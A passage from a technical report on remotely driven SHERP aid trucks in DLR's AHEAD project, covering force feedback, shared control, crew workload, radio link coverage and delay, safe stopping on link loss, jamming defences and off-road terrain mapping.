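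The sudden loss of force is a drawback, though. Panzirsch, Singh and colleagues measured it in *Enhancing the Force Transparency of the Energy-Reflection Based Time Domain Passivity Approach* (2024), using a robot arm pressing against a wall. The controller removed 8.9 percent of the force on the operator's side at a delay of 100 milliseconds and 50.4 percent at 400 milliseconds. An operator who tried to ease off gently could slip back towards the wall because the resistance had vanished. A new version of the controller, which returns part of the energy early, cut the loss at 400 milliseconds to 17.4 percent.

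A truck on soft ground is very different from an arm against a wall, so these percentages do not carry over to AHEAD. But they suggest that AHEAD's operators should not judge the ground by feel alone when the delay is long, because a lever may feel light either because the ground is smooth or because the controller is damping heavily in response to the slow link.

### Whether feedback improves the driving

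The rover study by Sierotowicz and colleagues is the closest DLR has come to measuring how much force feedback helps. Sixteen people in a separate room drove a 30 kg rover through a narrow gap, along the inside of a curved rock formation and past a boulder. They drove with and without the fictitious force, and with either no delay or an 800-millisecond delay.

| Average | No delay, no force | No delay, with force | 800 ms, no force | 800 ms, with force |
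|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Collisions | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Sideways obstacle force (newtons) | 3.29 | 2.67 | 3.16 | 2.08 |

People drove more slowly with force feedback, and the sideways obstacle force was lower, which means that they steered towards obstacles less often. The collision figures do not confirm the researchers' interpretation that this made navigation safer. With force feedback, there were fewer collisions at a delay of 800 milliseconds but more without delay, and neither difference was statistically significant. Every participant drove without delay first, so practice may have offset some of the delay's effect. The study shows that force feedback makes people more cautious near obstacles, but not that it prevents crashes.

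A moving seat gives the operator feedback by tilting and shaking to reproduce the vehicle's acceleration, braking and cornering. *A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by DLR and Delft University of Technology, compared three ways of driving a real vehicle at low speed: from inside it, remotely with a moving seat, and remotely without one. The seat's motion did not measurably improve performance or driving experience, and both remote setups were significantly worse than driving from inside the vehicle. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) suggests that a simpler workstation could be enough for car parks, logistics centres and industrial sites.

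That is good news for a container that has to travel to South Sudan, since a motion platform is heavy, expensive and one more thing to repair. The result is less certain to hold for a truck tipping over the edge of a riverbank, where feeling the tilt is far more useful to a driver than it is in a car park. A force in the levers that varies with tilt, or a simple tilt gauge on the screen, could give the same information at much lower cost. The other finding is worse for AHEAD, because if people drive worse from a remote seat even at low speed, the operator needs some help from software.

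### Direct driving, assisted driving and supervised driving

The usual fault in direct remote driving is steering too much. Papaioannou (2023), in *Motion comfort and driver feel*, reports that people turned the steering wheel about 25 percent faster when driving remotely than when driving normally, and that motion sickness rose by about the same amount. Delay makes this worse because the operator steers, sees no response yet, steers more, and then has to correct a turn that is too sharp.

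In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020), three experienced operators drove a simulated robot through a disaster site about 24 metres across, with a one-second delay on their commands and only 2.5 video frames per second. Each made four runs alone and four with software that steered away from obstacles. When driving alone, they often overcorrected, and hit things even in straight corridors. With the software's help, the average run time fell from 205 seconds to 158, and average collisions fell from 2.8 to 0.25.

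The software in this experiment did not wait for a mistake. It continuously averaged its own command with the operator's:

final command = a × operator's command + (1 − a) × software's command

The researchers set a to 0.5, so the operator's and the software's commands counted equally. If the operator turns right at 20 degrees per second and the software turns left at 10, the robot turns right at five. Averaging can go wrong when two choices are both good. If the operator wants to pass a tree on the right and the software wants to pass it equally far on the left, the average leads straight into the tree. Operators in the experiment felt that the robot largely agreed with them, but a flooded plain offers many more ways round an obstacle than a corridor does. Software that only slows or stops the truck would avoid this problem.

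Disagreement between the driver and the software can also cancel the gain in speed. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır had 14 volunteers drive a real robot with a faulty motion sensor and a weak wireless link through a construction area and a laboratory. Nobody crashed, but assisted driving was not significantly faster than manual driving. Some volunteers were frustrated, probably because the software took more control as the robot approached its goal and resisted their last corrections. That would be a poor design for an aid truck, because people are most likely to be standing near the destination.

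The broadest comparison is *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024). Eight experts rated six ways for a distant person to help an automated car that had stopped, based on videos of five road situations rather than any actual driving. Direct driving came last for time, mental demand, robustness against a poor network and the risk from human error, but first for controllability, meaning how well the operator can judge a situation and respond to it. Assisted driving came first overall because the experts thought it suited the widest range of situations. They preferred driving to remote assistance when a scene keeps changing, when the operator has to negotiate with other people, or when the view is poor and the distance long. An aid truck's last leg can involve all of these conditions.

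The experts assumed that assisted driving included collision avoidance and direct driving did not, which partly explains the ranking. They also ranked assisted driving last for a situation in which bad weather had made the car stop for an object that did not exist. A SHERP would have this problem constantly, because it can push through reeds and climb over a log, but a laser scanner registers both as solid obstacles. The operator must be able to override the automatic braking, as Brecht and colleagues also recommend.

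Recent off-road research has turned to such disagreements about the ground. In their survey *Tele-Traversability*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator judges the terrain from late and incomplete pictures, while the robot judges it on the spot from its own sensors. Either can be wrong. When unsure, novices tend to drive more cautiously than experienced operators, so the same braking limit may suit one crew member and obstruct another.

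One way to divide the work is for the software to give advice and the person to drive. In *PATH* (October 2026), Meng, Wang and colleagues tested a system that suggests a route and a speed, and adapts both to whether the operator prefers bold or cautious driving. Fifteen people made 225 remotely driven runs off-road at up to 1.2 metres per second (about 4.3 km/h), well below the 10 km/h assumed for a SHERP in the tonnage example. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, was 34.7 without advice and 22.2 with it.

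None of these experiments tested supervised driving over a long route, so its row in this table is mostly inference:

| | Workload | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote driving | Highest, because the operator makes every correction | Slow when there is delay, since operators stop and wait to see what happened | Steering too much, or missing something on the screen |
| Assisted remote driving | Usually lower, unless the operator has to fight the software | 23 percent less time in one simulation, no significant gain in one test with a real robot | Software brakes for harmless reeds, or resists a correct command |
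| Supervised driving | Little to do for long periods, then a great deal at once | Depends on how fast the software can drive safely | The operator notices a bad choice too late |

The driving mode should change along the route. Software can follow the plan across open, firm ground while the operator watches. The operator should drive with assistance at riverbanks, in thick vegetation and near people, and fall back on direct driving when the sensors are wrong. Switching modes may not in itself reduce performance much. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) reports similar outcomes for sharing control continuously and for switching it between person and software, although it tested a simulated indoor-style robot, not a truck.

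### Who drove the truck in June 2024

It is hard to tell how close AHEAD has come to this arrangement, because DLR's magazine describes mostly automated driving, while WFP describes a driver teleoperating the truck. If software did most of the driving, the demonstration is evidence for supervised driving on rough ground; otherwise, it shows only that a person can drive a SHERP by radio from half a kilometre away.

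The magazine article opens with the operator steering the truck to a steep bank and down into the lake. Both accounts could therefore be right if software follows the easier parts of the route and a person drives at the water.

DLR's accounts of the demonstration omit three details that would show how the operator and the software divided the driving: the share of the distance the truck covered under software control, the number of times the operator took over, and the reason for each takeover. Future trials should record all three, because a truck that needs help every few hundred metres requires a different crew from one that needs it twice in 20 km.

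### How many people the container needs

AHEAD's partners describe a team in the container and one operator at the controls, but give no crew size, shift length or handover procedure. Military robot crews are a rough comparison. In *ASAP-MO* (2025), soldiers who work with remote ground robots said their vehicle seats at most three people, usually a technical chief, a driver and a drone operator. An aid crew would need the same three skills.

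It would also need a second driver. In the earlier tonnage example, a SHERP travelling at 10 km/h drives for eight hours a day to make two round trips on a 20 km leg. Two operators swapping every hour would each drive for four hours and hand over once during each two-hour crossing. A driver who also flew the drone between turns would get little rest. Four people is therefore a reasonable minimum for one truck working a full day, compared with one or two drivers for a SHERP with an occupied cab.

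The experiments described above were all too short to support a particular shift length. The tasks in the rover study took about 80 seconds each, and the runs in the simulated disaster site took about three minutes. Even so, Pappas and colleagues suspected that their expert operators were gradually becoming exhausted. Changing drivers every hour is a cautious but untested assumption. Heat may shorten the shifts further. DLR puts the average temperature in places like South Sudan at about 35 °C, and a metal container full of computers will be hotter unless the crew can power an air conditioner.

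One operator should handle one truck at a time, although looking after several could reduce the cost. A second truck could wait on firm ground while the first crosses a river. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people two minutes to guide between one and four simulated automated cars through roadworks. Participants could deal with several cars at once, but their performance fell as the number grew, and the researchers had found in pilot tests that four was very demanding. Handling several SHERPs in a swamp would be harder, because they can't avoid collisions by themselves as the simulated cars did, and the radio link adds a delay that the simulation didn't have.

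### Handing over and staying alert

It is safest to change operators while the truck is stopped on land. The new operator should watch the screens for several minutes beforehand, because a single picture does not show that the ground has been getting softer over the last kilometre. The outgoing operator then stops the truck and describes the next obstacle, any recent problems and the state of the radio link. Before driving on, the new operator tests the brake and makes a small steering movement. DLR has not published a handover procedure, so this one is a suggestion based on the risks.

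Software may hand over with much less warning. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that remote takeovers within seconds are unsafe at high speed, and that the vehicle should be stationary or moving at less than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). A SHERP would usually be slower than that, but at 10 km/h it still travels 28 metres in the ten seconds an operator might need to understand an unfamiliar scene. On land, the software can stop the truck while the operator assesses the scene, but in a river the current may carry a stopped truck away, so the operator should already be driving when it enters the water.

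An operator must also have been paying attention to take over. In another project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events. They complained that they lacked an all-round view and did not know when the automation could resume driving. Boredom is an additional problem for an aid truck's operator, who can easily look at the screen without noticing much after an hour of watching the truck follow a line correctly.

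A common safeguard, used on DLR's rover joystick, is a button that the operator has to hold down for the vehicle to move. It stops the vehicle if the operator collapses or leaves the seat, but a bored operator can hold it down for hours without paying attention. A better check would require a decision about the route. The software could stop the truck before every water crossing, narrow passage or group of people, and wait for the operator to look at the new pictures and choose to go on. This would add a few minutes per trip, but if the operator didn't respond, the truck would already be stopped short of the danger.

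## Keeping the radio link: coverage, delay and lost connections

An operator can do nothing once the pictures stop arriving, so AHEAD connects the truck in several ways at once. According to DLR's magazine article on the June 2024 demonstration, *New technologies for humanitarian aid*, mobile networks, satellite communication and broadband internet link the truck and the two control centres. A local radio network links the container directly to the truck.

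These connections have different weaknesses. Local radio needs no outside equipment but has a short range. A mobile network works only near a mast that still has power, and a flood may have cut that power. A satellite link can reach the most remote villages if the antenna has a clear view of the sky. Broadband presumably serves the two control centres, since a moving truck can't use a wired connection.

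The benefit of a second link depends on whether both links fail for the same reason. Suppose each link is down for one percent of a two-hour crossing, or 72 seconds. If the failures were unrelated, both would be down at once for less than one second in total. But a stand of wet trees can weaken the local radio and block the satellite signal at the same time, so the real figure would be higher.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) compared two links on a car driving through Modena, Italy, at about 30 km/h. The car sent each piece of video both by direct radio to roadside receivers and over 5G. Within range of the receivers, direct radio was faster for 96.7 percent of the pieces. (The printed formula implies that 5G was faster, but the rest of the paper consistently favours direct radio, so the sign in the formula is probably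 a misprint.) Outside that range, only 5G kept the video going. Modena has many roadside receivers joined by optical fibre, whereas AHEAD has one container, so its truck would leave direct radio coverage much sooner.

The link held throughout the 2024 demonstration, but according to WFP the driver was only about 500 metres from the truck, and a 20 km leg is 40 times that distance.

### From an elevation map to a data rate

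DLR calculated radio coverage before planning the route for that demonstration. *Terrain-Aware Communication Coverage Prediction for Cooperative Networked Robots in Unstructured Environments* (2021), by Staudinger, Giubilato, Wedler and other DLR engineers, describes such a calculation for rovers on the Moon. The software starts with an elevation map that combines satellite data with the rovers' own measurements. For each square of the map, it calculates the data rate a rover would get there.

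The worked figures below use their settings: a 100-milliwatt transmitter on a three-metre mast, a rover antenna one metre above the ground, a frequency of 5.9 gigahertz and a channel 40 megahertz wide. The rover is one kilometre away on flat ground. Engineers measure signal strength in decibels, where every ten decibels is a factor of ten.

1. The software checks whether any ground rises above the straight line between the two antennas. If so, it predicts no connection and stops there.
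2. It calculates how much the signal weakens on the way, which engineers call path loss. Part of the signal bounces off the ground and can strengthen or partly cancel the direct wave. Here the loss is about 111 decibels.
3. It compares the arriving signal with the receiver's own noise. The mast antenna concentrates the signal and adds ten decibels, so the signal arrives about ten decibels, or roughly ten times, stronger than the noise.
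4. It converts this ratio, S/N, into a data rate with Shannon's formula, which gives the most data a noisy channel of width B can carry: rate = ⅓ × B × log₂(1 + S/N). The factor of one third allows for the extra bits that correct errors. The result is about 47 megabits per second.

That is plenty for driving, since Hosseini (2018), in *Conception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems for Precise and Safe Control*, sent three camera pictures from a test car at three megabits per second. The danger is that the connection ends abruptly. In the lunar model, the receiver needs a signal at least one decibel above the noise. At that limit the formula still gives about 16 megabits per second, but a little further out there is no connection, so a sharp picture does not guarantee that the link will last another 50 metres.

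Staudinger and colleagues then simulated a drive of about one kilometre across hills and craters. The rover lost its connection between 270 and 320 metres along the route, and again between 450 and 800 metres, because the ground blocked the signal. Elsewhere, the data rate sometimes fell by half to three quarters within a few metres. A lower frequency smoothed out these dips but did not close the gaps. A second rover following behind to relay the signal closed the short gap and cut the long one from 350 metres to 120.

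### Hills, wet leaves and low antennas

Much of South Sudan's flood country is flat, so hills matter less there than distance. Far from the mast, the wave reflected off the ground cancels much of the direct one, and doubling the distance cuts the signal to about a sixteenth instead of a quarter. With the settings above, the link ends after about 1.7 km. Raising the rover's antenna from one metre to three extends it to nearly 3 km, and a ten-metre mast at the other end to about 5 km. A taller mast usually helps more than a stronger transmitter, because doubling the range by power alone would take about 16 times as much power.

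The Earth's curve also limits radio range. Even over flat ground, it blocks the line of sight between a ten-metre mast and a three-metre antenna after about 20 km. Covering 50 km would need a mast more than 100 metres high, or a drone relaying the signal from that height. Local radio alone can therefore serve only the shorter final legs in DLR's range of five to 50 km.

Vegetation makes this worse, and a model built for the Moon doesn't include it. Leaves hold water, which absorbs radio energy, and rain on the leaves increases the loss. The loss is greatest at high frequencies. If wet reeds and trees weakened the signal by another 20 decibels (an assumed figure), the range of 1.7 km would shrink to about 500 metres. AHEAD's planners would have to add vegetation to the elevation map, or measure the signal along the route with a drone before the truck sets out.

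A river crossing combines several of these problems. The antenna sits lower when the truck floats, and a high bank may block its line of sight to the mast just as the operator is looking for a place to drive the truck out.

No plan will predict every gap in coverage, so the operator also needs a live warning. Signal bars show that the link is getting weaker but not which way to turn. Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017), in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, put directional antennas on the four corners of a small robot and compared their signals. A border around the video showed green towards the stronger signal and red towards the weaker one. People searching a maze with this display found more objects and aborted fewer missions than people who had ordinary signal bars. The maze was indoors, but a SHERP has plenty of room for four antennas, and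 the driver of a truck at the edge of coverage also has to decide which way to turn.

### Where half a second goes

The delay has two parts: video reaches the operator late, and the operator's commands take effect late. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both on a car in Luxembourg. To time the steering, they fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, and measured how long the car's wheel took to follow. To time the video, they placed a small light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen. The median total delay was about half a second (516 milliseconds on 4G and 498 on 5G).

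| Step (5G) | Average time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Camera captures and delivers the picture | About 120 (estimated from the remainder) |
| Computer in the car prepares the video | 39 |
| Network carries the video | 15 |
| Computer in the control room decodes it | 10.5 |
| Screen shows it | 8 |
| Operator's steering wheel registers a movement | 5 |
| Computers process the command | 20 |
| Network carries the command | 10 |
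| Car's motor turns the steering | About 270 (estimated from the remainder) |

The network accounts for only 25 of the 500 milliseconds. The camera and the steering motor take almost 400, so replacing them with faster parts would reduce the delay far more than a faster network would. These figures come from a car standing still in a car park, and the delay may be longer in a moving vehicle with a weak signal. AHEAD's truck has different cameras and motors, and DLR has not published the truck's delay.

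The choice of video compression also affects the delay. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) compares several methods and finds H.264 and H.265 better suited to remote driving than MJPEG, which compresses every picture separately and so sends more data.

A satellite link can add considerable delay, depending on the satellite's height, which DLR's descriptions of AHEAD do not specify. A geostationary satellite orbits almost 36,000 km up, so a signal takes about 240 milliseconds to travel up and down again. The video and the returning command would each make this trip, adding about 480 milliseconds. With the delay from the Luxembourg car's cameras and motors, the total would be nearly one second. Delays this long can also make force feedback unstable, although Panzirsch, Bechtel and Hulin (2024), in *Model-Augmented Energy-Flow Reference for High-Delay Telemanipulation*,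 kept a robot arm under control with a delay of 1.6 seconds.

Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 550 km, so distance adds only about four milliseconds each way, not counting time in ground stations and cables. The problem with Starlink is interruptions. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (Zhao, Baude and colleagues, 2026) reports on a drive of about 500 km through the American Midwest with a Starlink antenna on the vehicle's roof. The antenna routinely changes satellites every 15 seconds, and tries others in between if something blocks its view. On the moving vehicle, searching for a satellite accounted for as much as 45 percent of the time without a connection.

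Zhao and colleagues also tested a stationary antenna among trees that blocked 18 percent of its view. It sometimes failed to connect to several satellites in a row, and the interruptions grew longer. This is a problem for a truck that stops when it loses its link, because it may stop under the branches that blocked the signal.

### How much delay a driver can cope with

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Recordings of brain activity suggested extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues propose 400 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay, which the Luxembourg car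 exceeded while parked.

Other experiments found different limits. In 180 simulated runs, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that steering became unstable quite suddenly when the video was between 150 and 225 milliseconds late. A program did the steering, and unlike a person, it could not choose to slow down. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), people guiding a surgical robot reached their target in 30 of 32 attempts at each of two one-way delays, 15 and 300 milliseconds.

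Much of this disagreement probably comes from speed, because the faster a vehicle goes, the farther it moves before a driver's correction takes effect. In the force-feedback study described earlier, DLR's rover moved only about ten centimetres during a delay of 800 milliseconds, and its drivers managed well enough. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average delay of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres. It concludes that remote driving with this delay can be safe below 20 km/h. In half a second, a SHERP would move 1.4 metres at 10 km/h and 0.7 metres at 5 km/h. An operator can therefore make up for a slow link by driving slowly, at least on land.

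A changing delay is harder to allow for, because the operator can't learn when the truck will respond. Tang Chen (2015), in *Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles*, concludes from earlier research that variable delays harm performance more than constant ones. The surgical experiment supports this only weakly. Failures rose from two to four when the delay varied more, but these numbers are small, and the average time did not rise steadily.

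Engineers can make the delay constant by holding back the pictures that arrive early. Hosseini measured delays on a 4G network averaging 138 milliseconds, with a maximum of 445, and describes buffering the video to a steady 500, which gives the operator a smooth but always late picture. At 10 km/h, the truck travels one metre in the 362 milliseconds added to the average delay. This is acceptable on open ground but a serious drawback with people nearby.

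### Stopping distance and speed limits

If someone steps in front of the truck, it keeps moving while the picture travels to the container, while the operator reacts, and while the command travels back. Only then does it brake. The total distance is:

d = v × (t_delay + t_reaction) + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the speed in metres per second and a is the braking deceleration. The table assumes that the operator reacts in one second and that the truck brakes at 2 m/s², which is gentle for a car on a dry road but may be too high for mud. DLR has not published either figure for AHEAD. The last column assumes that a computer on the truck detects the person and starts braking within 0.2 seconds, without waiting for the operator.

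| Speed | Operator, 0.3 s delay | Operator, 0.5 s delay | Operator, 1 s delay | Onboard stop, 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 2.3 m | 2.6 m | 3.3 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 km/h | 5.5 m | 6.1 m | 7.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 20 km/h | 15 m | 16 m | 19 m | 8.8 m |

Slowing from 20 to 10 km/h shortens the stopping distance more than any improvement to the link in this table. At 10 km/h, the onboard system stops the truck in less than half the distance the operator needs even with the shortest delay, mainly because it removes the one second of human reaction time. Automatic braking is therefore worth having even with a perfect radio link. Hosseini built a version for cars that predicts where people and vehicles are about to move, and brakes for dangers the operator can't yet see because of the delay.

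Turned round, the formula gives a speed limit for a given clear distance D, where t is the delay and reaction time together:

v = a × (√(t² + 2D ÷ a) − t)

If the operator can see only five metres of clear ground between reeds, the truck should not exceed 7.2 km/h with a one-second delay, or 9.3 km/h with a 0.3-second delay. An onboard automatic stop would allow 14.7 km/h, but only if its sensors reliably detect a person among the reeds, and it would be reckless to drive that fast relying on them. Because the safe speed varies with delay and visibility, a single limit for the whole trip makes little sense. The truck's computer could measure the delay continuously and lower the permitted speed whenever the delay grows or the operator can see less ground ahead.

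### Driving with a late picture

One way to make delayed video less harmful is a predictive display, which Tang Chen describes from a colleague's work at the Technical University of Munich. Software uses the vehicle's last known position, the delay and the commands already on their way to calculate where the vehicle should be now, then draws it there on top of the old picture. At 10 km/h with a one-second delay, the drawing would appear 2.8 metres ahead of where the camera was when it took the picture. The prediction is only as good as the software's model of the vehicle. It would be least accurate where the operator most needs it, such as on mud, where the wheels may spin, or in a river, where the current pushes the truck sideways.

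Another way is to send the vehicle target positions instead of steering movements. In *Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni, 2023), the operator's side sends a series of these positions, each timed to arrive when it is about one second ahead of the vehicle, and the vehicle steers itself towards them. In simulations with strong crosswinds and slippery patches, this worked with only a motion sensor and sensors for wheel speed and steering angle. It did not need satellite positioning, so it would be useful where satellite signals are jammed. But a computer model stood in for the human operator, and the simulated car had far better grip than a SHERP would have in a swamp, where spinning wheels would make the truck appear to have moved further than it had.

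Both methods help only while the link works. Tang Chen's own method, the "free corridor", is designed for when the link fails. The software draws a strip on the video showing the ground that the vehicle would cover if it braked hard at that moment. The operator has to keep this strip clear of obstacles at all times. If the link fails, the vehicle brakes by itself and stops inside the strip.

The strip's radius is the vehicle's speed divided by its rate of turn, so a SHERP moving at 10 km/h and turning at 11 degrees per second would follow a curve with a radius of about 14 metres. The strip's length is the braking distance plus the distance the vehicle covers before the computer detects the failure. If detection takes half a second, the strip is 3.3 metres long. The strip on the screen is also out of date, so a delay of half a second requires another 1.4 metres.

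Tang Chen tested the corridor in simulation and on a real car, and showed that it could bring the car to a safe stop. The corridor protects only against stationary obstacles. A child could still run into it after the link is lost, so the AHEAD truck would also need sensors that can stop it sooner. The method also depends on knowing how well the tyres grip, and AHEAD's corridor would have to be longer on wet ground.

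### When stopping is the wrong response

AHEAD's truck stops by itself when it loses contact with its operator. DLR's *Remote-controlled SHERP vehicle successfully tested* gives this as a reason for fitting the truck with cameras and laser scanners.

The truck's computer must first detect that the link has really failed. Commonly, the control room sends a short signal many times a second, and the truck brakes if none arrives within a set time. A limit of 0.2 seconds would stop the truck quickly and would suit a good 4G network, on which Hosseini reports that short messages took at most 70 milliseconds to reach the car. That limit may be too short for a satellite link. A Starlink antenna would make about 480 routine satellite changes during a two-hour crossing, and if one in 100 caused a false alarm, the truck would stop unnecessarily about five times. With a limit of half a second, the truck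 would not brake for the shortest interruptions, but at 10 km/h it would travel 0.8 metres further before braking when the link did fail.

On firm, empty ground, stopping is right. Tang Chen cites a definition under which a vehicle is in a safe state when it is standing still, or moving slowly, in a place that is not hazardous. Much of a last leg is hazardous, so a truck that stops there does not meet this definition. DLR describes no exceptions to the rule, so the cases below are inferred from the dangers on the route, not from AHEAD's tests.

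A SHERP drifts if its wheels stop in water. A current of half a metre per second would carry it 30 metres in one minute, perhaps past the only bank gentle enough to climb. The truck would be safer finishing the crossing or returning to the bank it came from, whichever is closer and still reachable. To do this, it must track its position and heading and correct for the current by itself.

Stopping on a mined track does no harm, because a pressure mine needs something to press on it. The safest way out is over ground the tyres have already crossed, but a mine may lie just beside their path or may have failed to go off the first time. A two-metre error in satellite positioning could put the truck on untested ground, so it would have to use its cameras to follow its own ruts. It is better for the truck to wait for the link to return than to try this on its own.

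A truck that loses radio contact should stop, even though stopping during an attack lets the attackers take it. Its computer can't distinguish an ambush from a radio failure, and a truck that sped up whenever it lost contact would endanger anyone on the track. With nobody on board, losing a tonne or two of food is the lesser harm.

If a truck loses its radio link among people, it should stop. It should stay stopped after the link comes back until the operator has looked all round it and sounded the horn, because someone may have sat down in the shade of a wheel while the screen was dark.

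### Waiting, going back or going on alone

Once the truck has stopped on land, it can wait, retrace its route to the last place with a good signal, or carry on without an operator.

| Response | What the truck needs on board | Where it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Detection of the lost link, automatic brakes, a battery that lasts | Firm ground, mined tracks, near people | The link never returns, or rising water reaches the truck |
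| Retrace the route | A record of its path and signal strength, sensors facing backwards, obstacle detection | A short way back over empty ground | Someone has walked up behind it, or its own wheels have churned the track into mud |
| Continue alone | Everything that full autonomy needs for that stretch | Finishing a water crossing, or a short gap that planners have checked | It meets something unexpected with nobody to ask |

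Waiting needs the least technology and should be the first response almost everywhere on land. It works well when a satellite change or a passing storm has caused the break. It will not help if the truck has stopped where a hill blocks the signal. The team would then have to extend the link to the truck, for example by sending up a drone with a relay. That is much safer than sending a mechanic, since the drone only has to get within radio range.

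If no relay is available, reversing a short distance may restore the link. In the lunar simulation, the signal could change greatly within a few metres, and a rover that had just entered a gap would have had coverage right behind it. The truck should reverse slowly, stop for any obstacle, and stop as soon as it regains the link. It should not reverse where the drone's last pictures showed people on the track.

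Letting a truck drive on alone through a radio gap is riskier when the gap is long. At 5 km/h, a truck would cross the 50-metre gap in that simulation in 36 seconds, but the 350-metre gap would take more than four minutes, during which the operator could not see what was happening. Radio gaps also tend to occur where driving is hard, because dips, thick vegetation and river channels block signals and are where software is most likely to misjudge the ground.

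A middle way between stopping at once and driving on freely is for the operator to approve one stretch of path at a time. In a system by another Munich colleague, which Tang Chen describes, the operator draws and confirms the next stretch. The vehicle follows it and stops at its end if nothing new arrives. For a SHERP, each confirmed stretch could end at a place where it is safe to wait. Before a river, the operator would check both banks and then approve the whole crossing. If the link failed halfway, the truck would continue to the far bank and stop there. It would still brake for an obstacle in its path, though in moving water braking would protect it only partly.

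So a remotely driven truck needs some autonomy. It must at least detect a lost link, brake and hold its position. To cross water safely, it must also steer to a bank without help. These are limited tasks on ground that a person has just looked at, and they are much easier than driving 20 km across an unfamiliar swamp. But every gap in coverage that the planners cannot close adds to what the truck must handle, and spending on masts, relays and a second link reduces how much the software has to do alone.

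### Jamming and hijacking

Some link failures are deliberate. A jammer transmits strong noise on the truck's frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. If a truck always stops when it loses contact, an attacker can also use jamming to choose where it stops. The WFP air service has reported jamming of satellite positioning in flight, so this kind of interference already affects aid work.

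Links on different frequencies make jamming harder, as one weak jammer may not cover them all. Directional antennas help too, because they pick up less noise from the side. Neither will stop a well-equipped army from jamming the link. Where such jamming is likely, the officer should get the agreement of whoever controls the area or not send the truck.

Jamming can also mislead the operator about where the truck is. A false positioning signal may show it on the planned route when it has drifted towards a ditch. The truck's computer should compare the satellite position with the position estimated from its cameras and wheel sensors, and stop on land if the two differ by more than a few metres.

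Hijacking means that someone else sends the truck commands. As a basic defence, the truck accepts only messages that carry a cryptographic signature from its own control room and a counter, which prevents an attacker from recording a command and sending it again. Encrypting the video also matters because it shows the truck's route and the faces of people waiting for food. The Munich test car sent its data through an encrypted connection as early as 2015. These measures do not protect against someone who steals the keys or walks into the container, so the team also needs a way to cancel a control station's access from elsewhere.

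DLR reports that it ensured and validated "robust and secure" communication between the container and the truck in June 2024, but does not say whether anyone tried to jam the link or break into it. A more realistic trial should include both kinds of attack and a planned loss of contact on land and in the water, with a rescue boat standing by.

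## Reading ground that has no road

A short stopping distance helps only if the operator or the truck's computer recognises the danger in time. Away from roads, recognising danger is often harder than stopping, because a flat green patch may be a meadow, a ditch full of grass or plants floating on a river.

Traversability means whether a particular vehicle can cross a particular patch of ground, and at what risk. Feng and colleagues explain that it depends on the terrain, the vehicle's abilities and how much risk is acceptable. For example, a SHERP can climb a log half a metre thick that would stop a car.

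DLR planned software for its KI4HE project that would locate the truck in unfamiliar surroundings, model those surroundings and label what is in them. The project description gives no accuracy figures, so the best evidence on how such software performs comes from other vehicles.

### From laser pulses to a steering command

Suppose a SHERP is driving at 10 km/h beside a flooded channel, with brown water of unknown depth to its left. Straight ahead, a strip of grass one metre high hides a ditch one metre wide. A longer route to the right crosses short, trampled grass. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road system whose main steps would also apply here.

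The computer first works out where the truck is so that it can combine measurements from many moments into one map. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale off-road vehicle, notes that satellite positioning is often unreliable off the road. Triest and colleagues therefore match each laser scan with earlier ones and add data from a motion sensor. If the truck's estimated heading is wrong by even one degree, a bush 20 metres away appears 35 centimetres out of place on the map.

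The map is a grid of 40-centimetre squares that reaches 50 metres in each direction. For each square, the computer estimates the height and slope of the ground and how far anything sticks up from it. *Overcoming Nature*, by Wimmer, Koczka and Steinbauer-Wagner, describes robots that drive in the Austrian Alps and take the lowest laser return in each square as the ground. This works in thin grass, where some pulses reach the soil. In the dense strip ahead, no pulse reaches the bottom of the ditch, so the map shows level ground there. Most of the laser light glances off the water, which leaves gaps in the map.

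A neural network then fills the gaps. During training, it is given the map from one moment and learns to predict the fuller map the vehicle's sensors built up over the whole drive. In Triest and colleagues' tests, this extra training brought the planned paths 21 percent closer to a skilled driver's at the main test site, but only 9 percent closer at a second site that the network had not trained on.

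Next, an image model labels every pixel as grass, soil, water and so on, and each laser point takes the label of the pixel it falls on. Wimmer and colleagues combine the labels over time by adding up evidence. If a share p of the points in a square carries a certain label, that scan contributes:

evidence = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If 70 percent of the points in a scan are labelled "soil", the scan adds 0.85 to the log-odds of soil. Three such scans add 2.54, or a 93 percent probability of soil. The sum treats every scan as independent, but a model that labels brown water as soil once will probably do so again. After ten such scans, the map would give the wrong label a probability above 99.9 percent.

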